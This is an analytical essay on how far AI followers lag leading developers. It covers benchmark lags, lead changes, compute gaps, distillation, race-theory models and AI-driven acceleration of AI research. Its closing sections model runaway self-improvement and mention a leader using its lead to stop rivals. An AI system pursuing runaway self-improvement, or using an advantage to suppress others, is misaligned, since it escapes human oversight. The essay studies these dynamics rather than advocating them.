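Applying the same method to the rest of Epoch AI's list gives a lag of one to four months for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and about seven months for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Kimi K3's lag was about five months, which is shorter than Kimi K2 Thinking's but probably no shorter than R1's. The lag looks more like it is fluctuating around a steady level than shrinking toward zero.

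The gap also varies between skills, which an average doesn't show. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks it chose, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. None of the 35 tested hacking or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of mostly secret mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government test on 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The six-week lag figure would badly mislead a government worried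 about hacking.

### How often first place changed hands

The race among the American developers is closer. The table uses the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's list, starting with GPT-4. It counts a change in the lead only when a different developer sets a new record.

| Leader | First place from | Days held | Margin over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | 14 March 2023 | 352 | – |
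| Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus) | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 0.3 points |
| OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo) | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI (o1-mini) | 12 September 2024 | 200 | 6.6 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 31 March 2025 | 16 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 2.4 |
| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 2.0 |
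| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 | 0.8 |

OpenAI held first place for 86 percent of the little over three years up to June 2026, although the lead changed hands nine times. OpenAI's leads lasted almost seven months on average, and its rivals' leads lasted about six weeks. Each time a rival took the lead, OpenAI released a better model within three months. GPT-4's first run in the lead lasted nearly a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record.

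Most of the lead changes are also too small to be certain. In eight of the nine, the new leader was ahead by less than 3 points, and its error range overlapped with the old leader's. The exception is o1-mini, which beat the previous record by 6.6 points. It was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A slightly different set of benchmarks could easily remove some of the other lead changes or add new ones.

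Epoch AI's list runs only to August 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch AI's index, according to Globaia. That is a gain of nearly 12 points over Fable 5 in about five months, compared with about six on the trend since 2024. Fable 5.2 was also the top closed model on the Progress Index on 3 December. A jump of this size could lengthen the followers' lag, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

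### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons leave out models that developers have finished but not released. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. A model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, was released to the public on 9 June, 105 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview.

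Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, with a likely range of 158 to 166, according to the article. The best public model on 24 February scored 156. Anthropic's staff may therefore have been using a model about 5 points better than any public model, which is roughly four months of progress at the usual speed. The size of this gap is uncertain because the estimate is converted from a score on Anthropic's own version of the index, and the model staff used in February may have been an earlier, weaker version.

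Holding models back can change which developer appears to be ahead. In the table, OpenAI leads until 9 June 2026, and it was the first to offer the public a model at about the level of Mythos Preview, releasing GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. Anthropic may have had a model at that level two months earlier. But OpenAI's staff presumably also used GPT-5.5 Pro before its release, and because people outside the two companies don't know for how long, they can't say which was ahead that spring.

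Delaying a model's release can also make followers look closer than they are. On 3 December, Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 in February, Ergo was 282 days behind what Anthropic had in use. The actual lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. Open-weight developers have less reason to wait because many depend on releases to attract users. The public lag is therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

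A lead in publicly available models can shrink without anyone making progress. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 within days of releasing it, after a US government directive, ProPakistani reported. On 16 June, the best available model listed by Artificial Analysis was the older Claude Opus 4.8, which scored four points lower than Fable 5. Anyone measuring the gap from the best model on sale that week would have seen it suddenly narrow.

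Calendar lag measures a past interval, but one can also forecast how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected from past trends that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. They may have matched it sooner. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index, so the original Fable 5 must have scored lower. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, a Chinese open-weight model had passed Mythos Preview by 4 November, seven months after the announcement. However, the forecast used Epoch AI's index, and the result could be different there.

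## What keeps followers close in AI, and which race model fits

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far less computing power (*compute*). In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more.

### Computing power

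National totals show a similar gap. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American compute at about seven times China's, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine times.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Few Chinese sites match it, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. The estimate for the Chinese site is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the ratio could be between 8 and 32.

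The gap in chip production is probably wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, the ratio could be about 100 by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

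Chinese developers have not had to rely on Huawei. They also used Nvidia chips smuggled into China and rented others in data centers abroad, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by The Information. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way, and that computing was vital in training Kimi K3.

### When a trick narrows the gap

A follower with less compute does not necessarily fall further behind. Suppose capability depends on *effective compute*, which is a developer's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and every developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute then reaches each level of capability exactly one year later. Equal growth rates are therefore enough to keep the lag steady, but they do not explain why it is as short as it is.

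Epoch AI argues that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If it makes everyone's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. In general, the new gap is the old one multiplied by the leader's gain and divided by the follower's. The table applies this to hypothetical cases.

| Case | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Effective gap | Lag |
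|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new trick | 1 | 1 | 10 times | 12 months |
| Both use a new method | 3 | 3 | 10 times | 12 months |
| The method works better in bigger training runs | 4 | 3.1 | 13 times | 13.3 months |
| Only the leader has the method so far | 3 | 1 | 30 times | 17.7 months |
| Only the follower gains, by copying | 1 | 3 | 3.3 times | 6.3 months |

The average Chinese lag of seven months would correspond to a 3.8-fold gap in effective compute. If the gap in raw compute is tenfold, something else must have helped the followers about 2.6 times as much as the leaders.

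But that depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. If effective compute grew 50-fold a year, a tenfold gap in compute would put followers seven months behind, which would account for the whole lag without any copying. So we can't infer from the lag alone how much followers copy.

Epoch AI also sets a demanding test by asking whether tricks could make up for the whole tenfold gap. A follower would need to close the whole gap to catch up with the leader, but to stay seven months behind, it only has to keep improving as fast as the leader does.

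### Better algorithms

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and in many cases far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

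This means that the best models do not need the biggest training runs, which appears to help followers, but finding the algorithms also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with ten times the compute can test many more ideas. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a follower using a tenth of the leader's compute would get a factor of about 3.1 when the leader gets 4. This is the third case in the table, and it adds little more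 than a month to the follower's lag. The effect favours the leader, but matters much more for a university group with a thousandth of the leader's compute than for DeepSeek or Moonshot.

OpenAI and Anthropic also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. According to Freedom Frequency's article, both the salaries and the larger supply of compute attract them.

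Followers do invent things. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes developers toward risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a company planning an enormous training run prefers proven methods. Liu's theory also predicts that the follower will take risks and the leader will play safe. Even so, the largest advances of the past decade, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

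Better data may be harder to copy than better algorithms. A researcher who changes jobs can remember how an algorithm works, but not a few trillion words of carefully filtered text. Better data may also matter more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the data made training 12 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, the experiment used only public data, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of what the leaders keep private, and its largest training runs were millions of times smaller than theirs.

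If private algorithms and data favour the leader, the effect should have shown up in 2026. A model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast since February as it did from 2022 to 2025. Yet in October, DeepSeek's own researchers still put the Chinese lag at three to six months. Either followers sped up too, or the gap had not had time to widen. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so what customers can do with the models need not have improved seven times as fast.

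### Copied methods

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other developers also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others will put serious effort into it, much as the Soviet government did after Hiroshima.

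Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, and gives three reasons:

- A follower that understood a new method on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved on.
- MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.
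- Knowledge flows both ways. Leaders read followers' papers, and researchers move from universities and smaller companies to the leaders as well as in the other direction.

Training time explains why a follower stays behind, but not why it would fall further behind. A follower that copied everything and always needed three months to train would stay three months behind. Spending on experiments is better evidence, because a company that could simply copy would surely spend less on them. But Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that a company may need to run its own experiments even to understand what it copies.

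The claim that knowledge flows both ways is only partly convincing. Followers have published a great deal, and leaders can use it freely. But OpenAI already had its first reasoning model in September 2024, so it could learn from R1 only how to do the same thing more cheaply. Copying should usually help the follower more, because the follower learns the whole method while the leader learns an improvement to it. Leaders may well gain as much as they lose from staff moves, however, since they pay more and offer more compute.

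### Distillation

Distillation is the clearest case of a technique that helps only the follower. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, then trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gets thousands of worked solutions without first building a model that could find them.

The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on R1's answers, the results suggested that distillation cut the compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. The gap suggests that the larger figure comes from practising for one kind of problem. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one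 part of its training. Epoch AI concludes that distillation might cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

Smaller students learn less. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its students scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion, and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. A student can't learn to reason across many kinds of task from answers alone, so the developer still has to train it by trial and error, which takes compute and a large collection of practice tasks.

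In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion *tokens* (pieces of words) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation, even if entirely correct, does not show how much Claude's answers improved their models.

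A better test may be under way. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the newest American models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In internal discussions in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that losing all access to American models could widen the gap to nine months, from between three and six.

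In the steady-lag equation, the calendar lag is inversely proportional to the rate of copying. If followers' own research stays the same relative to the leader's, a rise in the lag from six months to nine means they would lose a third of their copying, and a rise from three months to nine means they would lose two-thirds. On DeepSeek's estimate, distillation therefore accounts for between a third and two-thirds of what followers get from leaders. This is one company's guess, passed on by a news site and then a newsletter, but the people who made it had reason to know.

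### How well the assumptions of race models fit

In the simplest race models, the first firm to finish wins the only prize, the market has room for one firm, everyone can see who is ahead, and a firm that stops cannot return. The AI industry fits none of these assumptions well.

Some competitors have different goals. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes American laboratories as betting that better hardware will yield transformative capabilities, and China as organised around open models and rapid deployment across its economy. A Chinese company can also lead in one product without being near the front overall. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives the example of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whose video generator is among the best in the world.

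Followers earn much less than leaders, though. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. The leaders can spend that income on more compute. Epoch AI also found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Chan told Congress that limited capital holds back Chinese startups.

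Despite this, new companies keep entering. Xiaomi, which makes phones and over a hundred other products, released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of the month, the model had reached OpenRouter's top three. Gul counts three companies at the American frontier and dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models.

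If ε-preemption were at work, a company years behind OpenAI would not have started. Some have started anyway, but this shows only that they expect to benefit, and they could be wrong. AI companies are not yet profitable, mainly because research costs so much, so the industry may not have room for all of them. Xiaomi and Meituan can also use a model in their own products, so they have a reason to build one even if they never catch up.

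Fewer companies have left the race than entered it, and falling behind does not seem to have been the main cause of retreat. Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia in November 2026, when the American government began requiring licences for such arrangements. One researcher at a leading Chinese company said that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training. They had kept going while they were months behind, and began to reconsider when they lost the means to stay that close.

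A rich company that falls behind in AI can also pay to try again, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues' model does not allow re-entry. Meta reportedly considered abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, but it also went on a hiring spree and started work on a new generation of models.

A developer's progress is mostly hidden until it releases a model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and that the last was a significant improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Outsiders know this only because Kaplan published the figures, two weeks after OpenAI published its own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing such figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).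 In the theory of hidden work, this kind of information lets a leader relax or makes a distant follower give up.

The AI race has also had no finish line so far. Companies earn money from each model and then start on the next. Some expect AI to become so capable at some point that the first company to get there wins something much larger. If they are sincere, they may act as if they are in a winner-take-all race, even though no such race has been run before, and accept losses that today's revenue could not justify.

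### Two models of AI races

Two economic models from 2026 drop the assumption that the loser gets nothing. Both were designed to study whether companies will slow down to avoid a catastrophe, but they also have to specify how much a company loses by being behind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has three laboratories share a commercial prize according to when they reach a very advanced form of AI. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on research and keeps to that choice. In the usual form of such a contest, a laboratory that arrives at time *T*<sub>i</sub> gets the share

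e^(−κ*T*<sub>i</sub>) / (sum of e^(−κ*T*<sub>j</sub>) over all laboratories)

where κ is the sensitivity of the prize to timing. Gan's main case has κ at about 0.075 a month. Three laboratories that arrive together get a third each. One that arrives six months after the other two gets 24 percent, and one that arrives a year late gets 17 percent. Being slightly late is therefore slightly costly, and nobody has a reason to quit over a small disadvantage.

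Gan's formula for arrival dates also shows how long a gap in compute might last without copying. In this model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. A laboratory that puts half its compute into research arrives after 18 months. One that puts in a quarter takes only 4.1 months longer, because its compute keeps growing while it works. Applying the formula to a rival with a tenth of the leaders' research compute gives an arrival after about 33 months, 15 months behind the leaders. Against two leaders, the rival would get 14 percent of the prize.

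These shares are only illustrative, because Gan chose the κ at which competing laboratories would spend half their compute on research rather than estimating it from sales. Latecomers seem to fare worse in today's market than that value implies. If the six Chinese companies count as one competitor seven months behind two leaders, their revenue implies a κ about three times as high, though they also give many models away and charge less for others.

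According to Gan, if all three laboratories published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. They would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Complete copying would therefore end both the lead and the race for it, at least among the laboratories that took part.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, there is no arrival date. Two companies earn profits continuously, at the rate

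e^(α*A* − β*B*)

where *A* is a company's own capability, *B* is its rival's, and α is larger than β. If the gap between them is *G*, the follower earns e^(−(α+β)*G*) times as much as the leader. With α at 2 and β at 1, values from one of the paper's illustrations, a gap of 0.1 leaves the follower with 74 percent of the leader's profit, and a gap of 0.5 leaves it with 22 percent.

Development costs nothing in this model, and a company can pause and resume whenever it likes, so the follower never quits. Because both companies have the same top speed, the gap stays the same while the leader keeps racing. The follower catches up only if the leader decides to wait, which it may do when the risk of disaster is high enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent, but a company that stops still earns money from the technology it has.

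The later paper also covers capabilities that rivals see only after deployment. Suppose two companies are both advancing at half speed, and one secretly speeds up to full speed. Its rival finds out only when the faster company deploys the result. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for about 105 days before the public got a model of its class. With a delay that long, the faster company would gain a lead of about 52 days' full-speed work before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that for some levels of risk, a long enough delay makes mutual restraint impossible.

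In the 1983 patent race model, a delay in seeing a rival's work helped a close follower stay in the race. In the newer model, both companies stay regardless, and the delay determines how large a lead one of them can build in secret. Assuming that both stay is closer to today's industry, where a company months behind still sells its models. But neither 2026 model includes copying in its main version, and Fudenberg and Koh's companies have equal resources, so neither model can explain why companies with a tenth of the compute have stayed so close.

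### Which course fits which competitors

The record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google looks most like competition between nearly level firms. They have comparable resources, each can keep months of work secret, and one good model is enough to take first place. In step-by-step theory, competition is fiercest when firms are nearly level. OpenAI held first place for a long time, so the three have not been perfectly equal, but none has been far enough behind to have a reason to give up.

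A steady lag fits the race between these companies and the best Chinese and open-weight developers. More compute, more revenue and higher pay let the leaders advance faster on their own. Distillation and copied methods help the followers keep up, and help them more when the gap is larger. This is also increasing dominance by Doraszelski's definition, since the leaders invest far more. That investment has kept them ahead, but so far it has not increased their lead in time.

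Leads are probably shorter among the Chinese developers. Many publish their models' weights, so a rival can start from the best available model instead of working backward from its answers. That would explain how Meituan did so well after entering so late. The evidence is weaker here because OpenRouter's rankings reflect price as well as quality, and Epoch AI warns that most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

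All of this describes a period when human researchers still set the pace, and the steady lag depends on conditions that changed in the autumn of 2026. The licensing rule for foreign data centers took effect on 19 November, two days after Nvidia announced a halt to sales to China, and both came within three months of the crackdown on distillation. If the Chinese lag grows to nine months in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether reduced access to chips or to the leading models' answers contributed more.

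## Whether AI that does AI research would make leads grow

When AI systems develop better AI systems (*research automation*), better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner. A developer's rate of progress then rises with its level, so a leader might pull away because it is ahead. Learning by doing had a similar effect in the equation for the gap, but a chip maker's experience only lowers the cost of making chips, whereas a better AI model can help with almost every step of building the next one.

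### When progress would run away

The feedback has to overcome two obstacles. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computing power, which better software does not supply.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Let *S* be the quality of its software, measured so that doubling *S* doubles the research labour the computers can do. Doubling the labour multiplies the speed of research by 2^α. If only labour mattered, α would be 1. It is lower if progress also depends on experiments, because the number of computers has not changed. Meanwhile, each doubling of *S* takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. The software then grows at the rate

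(d*S*/d*t*)/*S* = *cS*^(α − β)

where *c* is the growth rate when *S* is 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − α) times as long as the last, so progress runs away if α is greater than β. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| α | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 4.0 months |
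| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.9 months | 7.9 months | 9.1 months |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit into 12 months. In the second row, they would fit into about 46 months. In the last row, progress slows even though AI does all the work. Adding computers at a steady rate would keep progress going but would not cause runaway growth.

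People can hold up research too. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code took 90 percent of a project's time and review took 10 percent, writing the code ten times as fast would make the project only 5.3 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would be only ten times as fast.

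Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have studied acceleration that comes from software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that AI, once it has fully automated AI research, has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 percent. These estimates rest on their judgements about α, β and the limits of software, which nobody has measured well.

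*Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, compares acceleration through software alone with acceleration that also needs better chips or new chip factories. One company can improve software on the computers it already has. Making chips involves firms in many countries and takes longer, which gives others time to share in the gains. Acceleration through software alone would therefore favour the leader most.

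### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence that the feedback has begun. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

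That estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

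*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration in AI development. METR also found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes, however, that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

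Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. The cuts make the finding harder to trust, but they also suggest that Anthropic thinks a rival could use what METR saw.

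According to Mowshowitz, the finding went against what METR's staff had expected, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased it. The kind of task measured is a more serious worry. Developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on those tasks may be faster than progress on work with no clear answer.

Anthropic published its own figures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee it, and how developers divide their compute. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development.

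That share alone could not explain a doubling. If people still did the other 74 percent at their old speed, the total would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much as before. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, most of it must come from people working faster with AI's help.

### How much faster researchers have become

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

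1. Capability depends on compute as well as algorithms. If growth in compute does not speed up, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. They would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, and three times as fast if they had supplied half. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so by a factor of four to nine.
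3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. After several months of faster progress, it may be about ten times what people could do without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) separately infers from this increase that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

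Cotra's second step amounts to setting α at 0.5. With that value, doubling AI researchers' productivity speeds up the search for better algorithms by only 41 percent, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra still writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

METR's figure cannot show whether the speed-up will compound. A doubling of speed over one year fits any row of the earlier table, because adopting good coding tools could give research a large one-time boost even if later gains got harder. Evidence of runaway growth would have to show the speed-up itself increasing while compute grew at a constant rate.

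### A steady lag can hide a growing lead

Suppose progress does run away, and the leader's capability is 12/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date in months and *T* is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. This is the path in the first row of the earlier table. A follower takes the same path three months later.

| Months before *T* | Leader | Follower | Level gap | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
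| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 3 months |
| 6 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 months |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but the leader goes from being 1.25 times as capable as the follower to four times as capable. Tracking only the lag in months would miss this change. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

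The lag stays at three months because the follower automates its research too. When the follower reaches a given level, its own models help it as much as the leader's models helped the leader at that level. The feedback therefore widens the gap in capability without lengthening the lag. The lag would grow if the follower had fewer resources. For example, if it progressed half as fast as the leader did at every level, the lag would grow by half a month every month.

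No real process reaches *T*, so the formula must fail before then. Under the formula, the next doubling takes about two weeks when *T* is a month away, and 12 hours when it is a day away. But training a model can take weeks, and there is a limit to how much useful work a fixed number of computers can do.

If the leader hit a limit one month before *T*, its capability would stay at 12. The follower would rise from 3 to 4 after one month, to 6 after two and to 12 after three. This would erase the leader's fourfold advantage, unless the leader had used it to stop the follower.

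METR's estimate implies a milder version of the same effect. If leaders and followers all progress twice as fast, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag used to.

However, METR studied only Anthropic, which did not take first place on Epoch AI's index until June 2026. The acceleration may therefore at first have helped Anthropic catch up from close behind, although the company also had unreleased models.

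### Whether insights stay with one project

A follower that learns from the leader can avoid repeating some of the leader's work. In a series of blog posts in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how much rival AI projects would learn from a leader. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. He argued that progress could depend on a few deep insights, and that AI systems might differ so much in design that one project could not simply add another's improvements to its own.

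Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations, which spread through trade and imitation. He also argued that earlier jumps in economic growth had become less one-sided over time. Early farmers displaced many of the foragers around them, but the countries that industrialised first shared more of their gains with others.

So far, AI developers' experience supports Hanson on leaks. Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months, and developers routinely use each other's published methods. It is less clear who was right about insights. A few general methods, such as the Transformer, have mattered a great deal, but they needed huge amounts of data and many smaller improvements to work well.

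Even if every insight leaks, the same delay gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If insights take four months to reach followers and the leader's capability doubles every month, the leader will be 16 times as capable as they are. One project could therefore get far ahead, as Yudkowsky argues, even if everything leaks, as Hanson argues.

Research automation may also help knowledge spread faster from leaders to followers, because followers need to reproduce other people's work and AI models are getting better at this. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published study's results from the original code and data. The best models' success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

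### Renting or stealing the leader's models

Followers can also rent the leader's publicly available models to do research before they can build such models themselves. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models and found that the models were quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research.

How much this helps depends on how long the leader keeps a model to itself. Suppose the follower in the last table always does its research with the leader's newest published model.

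| Delay before publication | Leader's advantage one month before *T* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 times |
| 1 month | 2.3 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |

If the leader rents out its models without delay, the follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's, so the ratio stays at 1.25 and the lag shrinks from three months to about a week. If the leader waits three months, the rented models are no better than the follower's own, so they do not help. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for about three and a half months before the public got a model of its class. If such delays became normal, releasing models would do little to help a follower three months behind.

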